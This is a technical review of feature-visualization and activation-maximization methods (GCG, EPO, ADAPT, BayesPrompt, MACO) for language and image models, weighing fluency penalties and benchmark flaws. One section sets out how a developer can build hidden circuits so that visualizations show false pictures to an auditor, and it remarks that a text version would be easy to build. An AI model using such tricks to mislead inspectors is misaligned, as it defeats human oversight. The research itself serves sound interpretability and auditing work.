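The choice of target matters more. When Graham and colleagues maximized a latent's mean activation over the whole text instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4 percent of latents. It also had texts in the band for 98 latents instead of 80. They consider the peak a better target, partly because Neuronpedia ranks its corpus examples by peak activation.

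The comparison between GCG and EPO also depends on compute. Graham and colleagues ran GCG on one text at a time and EPO on eight. Cardoso and colleagues set no fluency band and let GCG improve six texts independently. In their tests, GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2 percent of 486 latents.

EPO's median text activated its latent 2.4 times as strongly as the strongest corpus example. In Thompson and colleagues' test on random directions, a 6-nat limit brought activations back to about the level of natural text. Here, texts pass the fluency test with higher activations than any corpus example. Some of these texts may be discoveries and others exploits, but the win rate counts both as successes.

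A few scores are also hard to trust. For one latent, a corpus example scored 35 times the recorded corpus maximum, which should be impossible. Some scores are negative, although an SAE latent normally can't go below zero. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark measures activations differently from Neuronpedia. The medians are more reliable than the means, since the corpus examples have a median of exactly 1, as they should.

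Results for individual latents are better evidence that the search can teach researchers something. One latent's corpus examples suggested that it responds to present-day celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with text about famous people from the past. Another latent fired mostly on the number "1", but its Neuronpedia description was misleading. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote texts that missed the pattern, while the EPO methods found it. Anyone can check both findings by writing a few plain sentences about historical figures or containing the number "1".

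### How loose is 9 nats?

A cross-entropy of 9 nats per token is a perplexity of about 8,100, twenty times the perplexity at 6 nats. That cross-entropy would be nearly five standard deviations above the mean for the 12-token slices of the Pile that Thompson and colleagues measured. Over a 36-token text, the extra 3 nats per token add up to 108 nats, which makes the text about $10^{47}$ times less probable than one at 6 nats per token.

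Two texts that Thompson and colleagues found would fall within the *ContextBench* band and show what text in this range looks like. For a neuron in layer 17, they found "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", which scored just under 9 nats. One of the texts that made the model predict "dog" began with "canine not running", continued with an equals sign and two curly brackets, and scored 8.8.

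The two limits are not directly comparable, because Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, roughly five times the size of Pythia's. A larger vocabulary tends to pack more text into each token, which raises the surprise per token. Natural text of 36 tokens, however, should have a lower average surprise than 12-token slices. For Gemma at 36 tokens, the equivalent of the 6-nat limit could be somewhat above or below 6, but 9 seems implausible.

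Graham and colleagues chose the band because it roughly matched text written by people. In the benchmark's second task, which asks for a sentence in a short story, all 66 human-written sentences fell inside it, which shows that the band is not too strict. It could still be too loose, depending on how much unnatural text it also admits. A simple way to test this would be to rescore the existing texts with a limit of 6 or 7 nats and count how many of EPO's wins remain.

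The appendix reports a test of whether cross-entropy agrees with human judgment. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task on a scale from 0 to 5, with 20 sentences each from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o. Sentences with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher average ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and the raters agreed closely.

That is a strong result for such a simple measure, but it concerns the order of the sentences, not a threshold for fluency. The correlation would be just as high if people considered everything above 5 nats nonsense. It also pools four methods that differ widely in fluency. GPT-4o's prose is easy to tell from EPO's fragments, so the correlation over all 80 sentences can be high even if cross-entropy ranks the sentences from any one method rather poorly. The sample had no texts from GCG, the least fluent method in the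 benchmark. It also had no sentences selected to fool the measure, which a search under a fluency penalty may end up producing.

The choice of cross-entropy band can determine which helper model wins in EPO-Assist. With GPT-4o, the texts had an average cross-entropy of 8.46 nats, close to the upper limit. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the average was 5.38 nats, but the texts had somewhat less effect on the model's predictions. Within the band, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60 percent of the time because more of its texts qualified. GPT-4o might have won more often if the limit had been higher.

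### Repetition and generic sentences

The lower limit of 3 nats guards against repetitive text, which has very low cross-entropy. A search can keep cross-entropy low by repeating whatever activates the feature. Shabalin and colleagues saw this with a latent for the word "quite". Some of the texts that activated it most strongly were little more than "quite" repeated, so the researchers chose to display more readable texts with weaker activation.

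A minimum cross-entropy excludes text that consists entirely of repetition, but repetition can also make room for gibberish. Imagine a 36-token text whose first 16 tokens are nonsense at 10 nats each, followed by 20 tokens that repeat part of it at 0.5 nats each. Its cross-entropy is

$$\frac{16 \times 10 + 20 \times 0.5}{36} \approx 4.7$$

which is comfortably inside the band. This may be part of the reason GCG did so well when the target was mean activation. To raise the mean, a latent has to be active on as many tokens as possible, and repeating its trigger is an obvious way to do that. *ContextBench* mentions a cluster of GCG texts that combined high mean activation with unusually low cross-entropy, which fits this explanation, although GCG has no fluency penalty at all.

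The lower limit was meant to catch repetition, but it may also have removed good prose. GPT-4o writes fluently, yet it had a text in the band for only 75 latents, probably because its texts for the others were too predictable. A perplexity of 20 (3 nats) is not unusual for a well-written sentence. Counting repeated words or phrases directly would catch repetition without excluding such sentences.

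Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that cross-entropy favors generic sentences, and people seldom write the most predictable thing. Shabalin and colleagues explain that EPO looks for peaks in the model's distribution over texts, whereas a corpus is closer to a sample from such a distribution. If a latent responds to both a stock phrase and an unusual one, a search with a heavy cross-entropy penalty will keep finding the stock phrase. A set of very fluent texts can therefore understate the range of text a latent responds to, even when every example is genuine.

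### Shortcuts in the story task

The story task shows what even an accurate fluency score misses. Each of its 67 items is a short story in which the method may rewrite one sentence to change the model's prediction for the last word. In one story, Max sets out on a new mountain trail, and the default sentence says he checked the forecast and packed extra water. The model predicts that he will reach the summit "triumphant", and the method has to make "injured" more likely. EPO rewrote the sentence as "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." This is the kind of rewrite the researchers wanted, since it gives Max a reason to get hurt.

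In another story, economic experts find a young politician's healthcare plan either "rash" or "sound". The intended solution is to make the plan look hasty. EPO instead produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the sentence makes "rash" more likely in its medical sense without making the plan look hasty.

A stricter limit would probably reject this sentence because it is so garbled, but the shortcut doesn't depend on the garbling. "He had recently recovered from shingles, with fever and a headache" is fluent and might well have the same effect. Other shortcuts in *ContextBench* barely change the text. To turn "secure" into "vulnerable" in a story about a new alarm system, EPO added "however" to the end of the sentence. Sometimes it just inserted the word it was supposed to elicit.

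More fluent methods can also use the target word itself. The appendix shows every method's solution for four stories, with the target words "less", "dead", "inept" and "rash". EPO-Assist used the target word in three of the four, as in "Many criticized the politician's proposals as rash and thoughtless." GCG used it in two, while EPO, GPT-4o and the human writer never did. Four stories are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a readable sentence can still contain the crudest shortcut. Banning the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", would remove these cases but still allow "shingles".

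It is not entirely clear how much help EPO-Assist had. The 2025 text of the paper says that GPT-4o was not given the target word in this role, but the prompt printed in its appendix includes it. The prompt in the revision describes the target word as unknown. If GPT-4o was given the word, its appearance in three sentences is not surprising.

Plain prompting had the best win rates here. GPT-4o, which was given the target word when used alone, beat EPO on 72.7 percent of the stories and EPO-Assist on 68.2 percent. However, EPO's average effect was slightly larger than GPT-4o's. Gradients are more useful when the target is an internal quantity that nobody can describe in advance.

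Graham and colleagues accept that a shortcut may be informative, because it reveals what the model's prediction depends on. The "shingles" sentence, for instance, suggests that the medical sense of "rash" can affect a prediction about economic policy. This helps someone studying which words disturb the model's predictions, but not someone studying how the model judges hasty politicians. The "however" case is harder to classify, since a human reader would also expect bad news after the contrast.

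ContextBench relies on manual inspection of some outputs to decide such cases, and it warns that human review remains necessary because its metrics cannot fully detect shortcuts. The story dataset would allow one automatic check, since it lists five acceptable target words for each story and the main evaluation uses only the first. A sentence that makes the plan look hasty should also raise the probability of words such as "reckless", while a sentence about shingles should raise only that of "rash".

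Neither method carries over easily to SAE latents. A reader recognizes "shingles" as a shortcut because the story makes the intended meaning of "rash" obvious. An unlabeled latent has no intended meaning to compare against, and the search was run to find one. A reader who sees several fluent texts about skin diseases will naturally conclude that the latent is about skin diseases, whether or not it ever activates on them in ordinary writing.

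## ADAPT and whether a fluency penalty makes text easier to interpret

EPO and its variants are based on the assumption that researchers can learn more about a feature from fluent text than from gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues tested this with human raters, who found text from a search with a fluency penalty no easier to interpret than text from the same search without one. The study was small, and parts of its design could have hidden a benefit, but it tests the assumption on SAE latents more directly than the benchmarks do.

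### How ADAPT searches

The raters also judged texts from ADAPT, a search method that Cardoso and colleagues designed to address the weaknesses of GCG. When the researchers ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest corpus activation. Starting from model-generated text led to a higher activation than starting from a string of random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

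ADAPT therefore builds its own starting texts with a beam search. It begins with single tokens, extends each text with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeps the texts that activate the latent most, and repeats. ADAPT reads the latent's value at the last token, so a search that only added tokens at the end would tend to repeat the latent's trigger word. To avoid this, ADAPT also inserts tokens in the middle.

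The main search lasts 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT randomly uses either GCG's gradient-guided swaps or replacements drawn from the model's predictions. It divides its texts into three groups and guarantees each group two places, so variants of one early success can't take every place. The remaining places go to the candidates that improved most on their group's best score.

ADAPT scores a text $t$ in round $r$ as

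$$a(t) - \lambda_r \max(0,\ H(t)-\tau), \qquad \lambda_r = \frac{\lambda_{max}}{1+e^{-s(r-r_{mid})}}$$

The weight $\lambda_r$ starts low, passes half its maximum at round $r_{mid}$ and levels off near $\lambda_{max}$, which was 3 in the experiments. The parameter $s$ sets how steeply it rises. The penalty applies only to cross-entropy above the threshold $\tau$, so making a text more generic or repetitive doesn't improve its score if it is already below $\tau$. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving text with the highest activation, whatever its fluency.

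Across 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of them, EPO on 78.6 percent, and BEAST, which uses only beam search, on 84 percent.

### What a penalty does to the search

If GCG tends to get stuck among gibberish, a fluency penalty might steer it toward text it can keep improving, which would be useful even when readability doesn't matter. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a constant penalty to GCG, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. They used 50 latents from the last three of the six layers they studied, oversampling those that had been difficult for GCG. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set.

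Some loss of activation was expected, since a penalized search no longer maximizes activation alone. On these latents, any help the penalty gave the search was too small to offset this loss. The result doesn't apply to ADAPT's own penalty, which has little effect in the early rounds, as Cardoso and colleagues point out. Fluency can still be useful to the search, because starting from fluent text did help.

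### The rating study

For the rating study, they added ten latents with activations above the corpus maximum, which made 60. Three raters saw three texts for each latent in random order: one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of 1, and one from ADAPT. They also saw an explanation of the latent, its top corpus examples and the model's three most likely continuations of each text. They rated each text on this scale:

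| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | The right general subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | A pattern that makes sense given the context but is not evident from the text alone |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the corpus examples, for example in language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples |

For plain GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, and nearly all the texts that beat the corpus maximum were interpretable. The fluency penalty made no significant difference, though it seemed to pull the ratings slightly toward the middle of the scale. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than GCG's.

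The correlation is decent evidence against the worst fear about unconstrained search, that the highest activations come from meaningless strings. If that were common, many texts with high activations would have had a rating of 1. But the correlation compares texts for different latents. A latent for a single word is easy to activate and easy to recognize, while a latent for some subtle property of sentence structure may be neither, and this alone would produce a correlation. Adding ten latents with high activations probably also strengthened the correlation. The figure therefore doesn't show that, of two texts for the same latent, the one with the higher activation is easier to interpret.

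The null result for the penalty is harder to assess. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Noisy ratings make small effects hard to detect. If the difference between a latent's two average ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, a test on 60 latents would usually miss a true improvement smaller than about a quarter of a point.

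The p-value reported for ADAPT (below $10^{-8}$) overstates the certainty of the result. The Wilcoxon statistic is 4,459.5, but 60 pairs can produce at most 1,830, so the test must have counted each rater's score separately, and three ratings of the same text are not independent. Even so, ADAPT's advantage may well be real.

The raters' prior knowledge matters more than the statistics. Fluency should help most when a researcher doesn't yet know what a latent encodes and has to guess from the text. These raters already had the explanation, so they only had to recognize a known pattern. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets will spot "magnet" in a string of fragments almost as easily as in a sentence. The scale also gives the top rating to texts that match the corpus examples. Thompson and colleagues' text with "ejemplo", which showed that a neuron that seemed to respond to English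 also responds to Spanish, would have scored at most 4, and a trigger that nobody had anticipated might have scored 1.

One of the raters was an author, and the authors also wrote the explanations. Random ordering hid which method had produced each text, but someone who had worked with GCG for months could recognize its gibberish in several scripts. A better test would be to show new raters only the optimized texts, ask them what the latent responds to, and check whether their answers predict its activation on fresh sentences.

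The raters judged texts from only one penalty strength, a weight of 1, which may have been weak. Most of the rated latents came from Gemma's later layers, where activations tend to be much higher. At this weight, a text that is 5 nats less fluent needs 5 more units of activation to make up for it, which is only 5 percent more for a latent whose best text reaches 100, but 50 percent more for a neuron that peaks at 10. Cardoso and colleagues give no cross-entropies for the rated texts, so the penalized ones may have been only slightly more fluent than the others.

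ADAPT's high ratings don't show that a fluency penalty makes text easier to interpret either. Besides using a penalty, ADAPT starts from text the model considers likely and takes half its mutations from the model's predictions, both of which also favor fluency. It also reaches higher activations than GCG, which could explain the ratings on its own. To isolate the penalty's effect, raters would need to see texts ADAPT produces with the penalty switched off.

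### Does aiming at a latent make the text specific?

Cardoso and colleagues also doubt on theoretical grounds that fluency is necessary. Text optimized to make a model obey a harmful request can work in several ways, such as suppressing the model's tendency to refuse or diverting its attention. But when researchers search for text that activates a latent, they have already specified which internal quantity should change. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that such a search achieves "mechanistic specificity by construction" and needs no additional constraint.

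This is right about the target, since a text that maximizes a latent can't succeed by activating some other part of the model. But fixing the target doesn't determine how the text reaches it or what effect the text has on the output. A latent's value depends on a single weighted sum of the activations at its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a layer's output has 2,304 numbers per token, so fixing the sum leaves 2,303 independent ways for those numbers to vary. In the earlier three-number example, three texts gave the same latent a value of 6 in different ways, and one of them had no effect on the output.

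Cardoso and colleagues describe one way a text can activate a latent without containing the content it normally tracks. Because the directions of latents overlap, strongly activating some latents can slightly activate others. Suppose ten unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction that the encoder reads for a latent. If a text raises each feature to 20, together they add 20 to the latent's pre-activation. The researchers expect this interference mainly at low activations, which fits their finding that texts with high activations are usually interpretable. But that finding is about the latents they tested, and choosing a latent as the target doesn't guarantee that the text will be interpretable.

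ADAPT concludes that optimizing for activation recovers meaningful patterns "rather than exploiting artifacts". The ratings support meaningful patterns for many latents, but they can't rule out artifacts because the raters couldn't see what happens inside the model. For example, a text could contain the word "magnet" but get most of its activation from the punctuation around it.

### Why GCG wins in one benchmark and loses in the other

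In the same experiments, plain GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2 percent of latents, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4 percent in *ContextBench*. The two benchmarks differ in several ways that affect the ranking:

| | Cardoso and colleagues | *ContextBench* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Highest activation at any fluency | Highest activation between 3 and 9 nats |
| GCG | Six independent texts | One text per run |
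| EPO | Six texts in one population | Eight texts in one population |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Text length | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) | 36 tokens |
| Gemma layers | Six, from 3 to 25 | 15 and later |

The fluency band contributes to EPO's lead over GCG, but EPO was also ahead without it. In *ContextBench*, 124 of GCG's 306 texts fell inside the band, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. Over all texts, fluent or not, EPO's mean activation was 3.33 times the corpus maximum and GCG's was 2.18 times.

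The search budgets probably explain much of the rest. With eight texts instead of one, EPO can try about eight times as many candidates in each round, and it ended up with about eight texts per latent, compared with three for GCG. In the tests by Cardoso and colleagues, EPO's six texts were versions of much the same text at different levels of fluency, while GCG made six separate attempts. GCG's results vary so much from run to run that six attempts give it a considerable advantage when only the best one counts.

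The choice of layers may also have contributed. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers but did worse toward the end of the model, and *ContextBench* has no latents from Gemma's early layers. Neither ranking therefore isolates the effect of the fluency penalty. Isolating it would require comparing eight independent GCG texts with EPO's eight on the same latents, and scoring the results both with and without the band.

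### Readable prompts that fit less well

A penalty has a similar cost when the target is a model's behavior instead of a latent. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions and had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. They then used GCG to find a different prompt $p$ that made those replies as probable as possible. To measure how closely its effect matched that of the original prompt $p^*$, they used the KL divergence, estimated from $n$ replies $d_i$:

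$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln P(d_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(d_i \mid p)\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the model responds to both prompts in exactly the same way. Garbled prompts often had a lower divergence than sensible paraphrases. For "Describe the star formation process", a mixture of word fragments and Cyrillic letters had a divergence of 4.4, compared with 16.3 for "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which GPT-4 generated from the model's replies.

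Melamed and colleagues then added a fluency penalty of 0.05 times the prompt's total surprise. The new prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but in 70 percent of cases the unpenalized prompt's effect was closer to the original's. Individual comparisons are noisy because each search started from a randomly picked GPT-4 suggestion, often a different one for the two searches. In one case where both started from the same suggestion, about a customer who had received the wrong item, the divergence fell from 8.6 to 0.9 without the penalty and to 1.7 with it. The penalized prompts were still poor English. One for "I started eating healthier" included the words "Has commence improvements Story your eating habits".

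Restricting the vocabulary did less harm. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that occur in English text. This got rid of the special characters without measurably reducing the match, so at least some of the strangeness was unnecessary, although the prompts were still unreadable.

These results don't show that the penalty made the prompts worse as explanations. A reader can infer the original instruction almost exactly from GPT-4's question about new stars, even though its KL divergence is 16.3. The model replies differently to a question than to a command, and the KL divergence includes every such difference. Similarly, a researcher may learn more about a latent from a readable text with a lower activation than from the text with the highest activation.

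In a newer experiment, however, a penalty reduced the fit without making the text more informative. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told a model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They searched for a prompt that made those numbers as probable as possible, hoping to recover the instruction. The table shows averages over four animals, with five runs each. The loss measures how poorly a prompt predicts the numbers, so lower is better.

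| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | Surprise of the prompt (nats per token) | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with fluency penalty | 0.517 | 4.38 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 | 18 of 20 |
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 2.80 | – |

GCG lowered the loss by 0.053 compared with no prompt. With the fluency penalty, the improvement shrank by almost 90 percent, to 0.006. The penalized prompts would pass a 6-nat limit, but they revealed nothing about the animal.

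SALVE, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, needs no fluency penalty because the model writes the text. It first optimizes a soft prompt, a list of embeddings that need not correspond to any words. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. Recovering the hidden instruction is unusually hard in this task because the numbers show no visible trace of the animal. When the instruction was obvious from the replies, several older methods also found related prompts.

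### Sampling instead of subtracting a penalty

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, also let language models propose the text, but they replace the search for a maximum with sampling. Their task is to recover a question $q$ from its answer $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(q \mid y) \propto P(y \mid q)\,P(q)$$

where $P(y \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives the answer after the question. $P(q)$ is the prior, the probability that the model gives the question itself. Taking logarithms gives $\ln P(y \mid q) + \ln P(q)$. For a question of $n$ tokens, $\ln P(q)$ equals $-nH(q)$, so this is the familiar objective with a fluency penalty. For a 10-token question, each nat of average surprise costs 10.

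The difference comes from whether the method maximizes this objective or samples from it. Imagine 10,000 sensible questions that are equally probable given the answer, and one garbled string that is ten times as probable as any of them. A perfect optimizer returns the garbled string. A sampler picks strings in proportion to their probability, so it returns the garbled string about once in a thousand tries.

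Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample questions with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. At each step, the algorithm proposes to replace, insert or delete a token, taking new tokens from a language model's predictions. It tends to accept changes that make the question and answer together more probable. If a change makes them ten times less probable, the algorithm accepts it about one time in ten, with a correction for how often it proposes each change. Sampling starts from a question written by a reverse model, which they trained to read an answer backward and continue into the question.

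They tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model. The sampled questions were more fluent than those from GCG, with or without a fluency penalty, but made the answer slightly less probable than the real questions did. A language model judge rated the sampled question the most plausible of four in 329 cases. It rated plain GCG's question highest in 13 cases, penalized GCG's in 6, and the one from a method that optimizes embeddings in the rest.

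That comparison gives the sampler a large advantage, because the other methods started from random tokens. When penalized GCG also started from the reverse model's question, it produced much more fluent text and came close to the sampler. Its objective hadn't changed, so the gibberish it produced from random tokens came at least partly from the search getting stuck. The same could be true of the penalized GCG texts that Cardoso and colleagues had people rate, so a disappointing result with a penalty may be due to the search rather than the penalty.

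It is also unclear how much the sampling contributed, because the chain accepted only about 2 percent of its proposals and the judge never saw the reverse model's unedited question. The results were readable but often vague. For the answer "Roger Federer", the real question was about Wimbledon singles titles, and the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page".

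Nobody in this study targeted a latent, and a latent would bring back a difficulty that Bayes' rule avoids here. The probabilities of the question and the answer are on the same scale, so the rule fixes their relative weight. An activation isn't a probability. To sample texts for a latent, a researcher would have to choose a number $\beta$ and sample from

$$\pi(t) \propto P(t)\,e^{\beta a(t)}$$

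The text that maximizes this also maximizes $a(t) - \lambda H(t)$ with $\lambda = n/\beta$, so choosing $\beta$ is the same problem as choosing a penalty weight. Sampling would still have the advantage of showing roughly how common different kinds of activating text are under the prior, whereas maximizing gives only the most extreme example.

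## Inception-V1 and whether synthetic images are processed like natural ones

Fluency scores and reader ratings evaluate only the finished text, so they don't show whether a model processes an optimized input the way it processes an ordinary one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this for image classifiers in *Don't trust your eyes*. Researchers use synthetic images to explain how a network processes photographs, so the network ought to process both along similar paths. Geirhos and colleagues first built networks that don't, to show that such networks are possible, and then tested an ordinary one.

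### A circuit that swaps one unit for another

Inception-V1 is an image classifier from Google that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, with one unit per class in its last layer. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to add a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut when someone searches for the image that activates it most.

The circuit has six units. D and F are the network's existing units for donuts and feathers. E is a small added classifier that looks at the input image and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The other three combine these values:

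$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is at least as large as any value D or F can reach. For example, suppose $k$ is 100 and an image has $D = 3$ and $F = 20$. If the image is a photograph, E is 1, so B is $\max(0, 3 - 100) = 0$, C is $\max(0, 20 + 100 - 100) = 20$, and A equals F. If it is synthetic, E is 0, so B is 3, C is $\max(0, 20 - 100) = 0$, and A equals D.

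A search for the image that maximizes A starts from noise, which E classifies as synthetic. While E classifies the image as synthetic, only D affects A. Because C stays at zero, its gradient is also zero and provides no information about the effect of feathers on A. This would change only if the search produced an image that E classified as a photograph, which doesn't happen in practice.

Geirhos and colleagues trained E on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, including unfinished ones from early in a search. It classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly. They then gave every unit in the last layer its own circuit, so that each unit produced the visualization of the unit 100 places away. The network's top-1 accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that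 contained a fixed picture.

Someone has to build this circuit on purpose, and there is no reason to think ordinary training produces it. A text version would be easy to build, though, because GCG's gibberish is so improbable that E could be little more than a perplexity threshold. A fluency penalty would help against that version, since E would classify fluent optimized text as natural and A would respond to its real feature.

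### Silent units in ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to mislead the search without a classifier. They used ResNet-50, another standard image network, and added a second term to the output $y$ of each unit in one of its middle layers:

$$\bar{y} = y + \max(0,\ \bar{\Theta} * x + b)$$

Here $\bar{\Theta} * x$ is the response of a new filter to the layer's input $x$. This filter combines the unit's original filter with a strong orthogonal component that carries the picture the attacker wants to show. The bias $b$ is so negative that the new term stays at zero on photographs. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the search pushes the activation past the threshold and the new term dominates.

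All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change. Its predictions also stayed the same on all 5,878 photographs in NINCO, which show objects outside the ImageNet classes. The manipulation worked just as well when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

The added term is a deliberately built dormant direction, like $x_3$ in the three-number example, except that it becomes active only when the search goes beyond the natural range. Geirhos and colleagues accept that stopping the search below some chosen activation might avoid it, though they expect an attacker to adapt. This is a reason to compare optimized and natural inputs at similar activations as well as at the optimizer's maximum.

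Matching activations is not a complete defense. In a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, photographs and synthetic images had more similar activations, and some units responded most strongly to a photograph. The researchers therefore based the threshold on the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum. The trick worked again, and accuracy fell only from 63.924 to 63.784 percent.

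### The check on an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues returned to the original Inception-V1 to find out whether anything similar happens without an attacker. They chose units in the last layer because we know what those units should respond to. For example, the unit for cats should respond to cats. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the values that are large for one image also tend to be large for the other.

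They then put a synthetic image's correlation with photographs of its class on a scale set by photographs alone:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

$r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes. A synthetic cat scores 1 if it resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

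The scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The result comes from ten randomly chosen classes with ten synthetic images each, because comparing everything would have taken about 1,800 years. It counts less against the visualizations in early layers, which respond to edges and textures, because two photographs of cats may have little more in common there than photographs of a cat and an airplane. The researchers excluded a few layers where the two baselines were within 0.01 of each other, and they agree that a good visualization could differ from photographs in such low-level details. The low scores in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, are harder to explain this way. The rise in scores toward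 the last layer is weak evidence for the visualizations, because the search that produces them maximizes a unit in that layer.

Another difficulty is that the correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those that don't contribute to the target. Photographs of cats often also contain sofas, lawns and people's hands, so a synthetic image without these would score lower even if its ears and whiskers activated the cat unit in the same way. The check therefore measures how similar the network's overall states are, which is not quite the same as whether they share a path to the target.

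A reviewer asked whether synthetic images fail the check simply because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with other collections, including NINCO, and found that two NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph. But the NINCO baseline compares photographs with each other, while the synthetic images are compared with a different kind of picture. A closer test would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats. If those pairs also score near 0, the check would mostly be detecting a change of style.

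Geirhos and colleagues say that failing the check is evidence against a visualization, but passing doesn't establish that it is trustworthy. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Maximally activating dataset examples pass automatically because they are natural inputs, but they can still mislead, as those for neuron 221 in BERT did.

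### Predicting a function from its peak

The same paper includes a theorem about what a user can infer from a unit's maximum. It treats the unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers and assumes an ideal search that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest values, along with those values. The user must then predict $f$ on another image.

Guessing halfway between a function's minimum and maximum is never off by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no way of interpreting the visualization guarantees a smaller error. For almost any function, there is another of the same type with exactly the same visualization on which the prediction is off by at least half the range.

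A function of one number shows why. Suppose $f$ has its minimum, 0, at $x = 0$ and its maximum, 1, at $x = 1$. It might rise to almost 1 immediately and stay there, or it might stay near 0 until just before $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$ the first version is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so any single guess is wrong by at least about half the range for one of them. Knowing that $f$ never falls doesn't help, because that is true of both versions.

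The result covers neural networks in general, including trained ones. Even the easier question of whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum has no guaranteed answer. A guarantee needs much stronger assumptions, for example that $f$ is a straight line in one variable, or that its rate of change stays below a small, known limit. A weighted sum of many pixels is already too complicated. If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, the input that maximizes the sum has every pixel at 0 or 1, which reveals the sign of each weight but not its size.

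This is a worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces functions like their counterexamples. They note that people shown synthetic images can tell, at a rate above chance, which of two photographs strongly activates a unit. However, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found that when people judged what causes a unit to activate, synthetic images helped little more than no images, and about as much as natural examples.

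Geirhos and colleagues also examined whether simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units, those where the search direction turned less in its first few steps were easier for people to interpret (correlation between turning and interpretability: −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive.

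The theorem undermines the claim that a unit detects feathers when the only evidence is a picture of feathers that activates it strongly. It doesn't favor corpus examples either, because knowing a few of the natural images that activate a unit most leaves the rest of the function just as undetermined. The built circuits also show that an outside auditor who relies on visualizations can't assume the network's developer hasn't altered them.

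Several weaker claims still hold. The synthetic input activates the unit to the recorded value. It can also suggest a hypothesis, which is how Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations. By the theorem, a researcher can't predict the unit's activations on new inputs from the peak alone, but can measure them with access to the model.

### Making synthetic images more natural

Researchers studying image networks have tried several constraints that play the role of a fluency penalty. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called MACO. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). When images are optimized to activate features in modern networks, the fine patterns become far too strong. MACO fixes every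 magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases.

In a test of MACO, 174 people looked at visualizations of a unit and then judged which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate it more. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw standard visualizations, which were not significantly better than no visualization. Here too, the more natural images activated the target less. When the researchers removed the random crops and noise that MACO applies during the search, the target's value rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images' distance from photographs, on a standard measure for comparing image sets, rose from 208.1 to 324.5.

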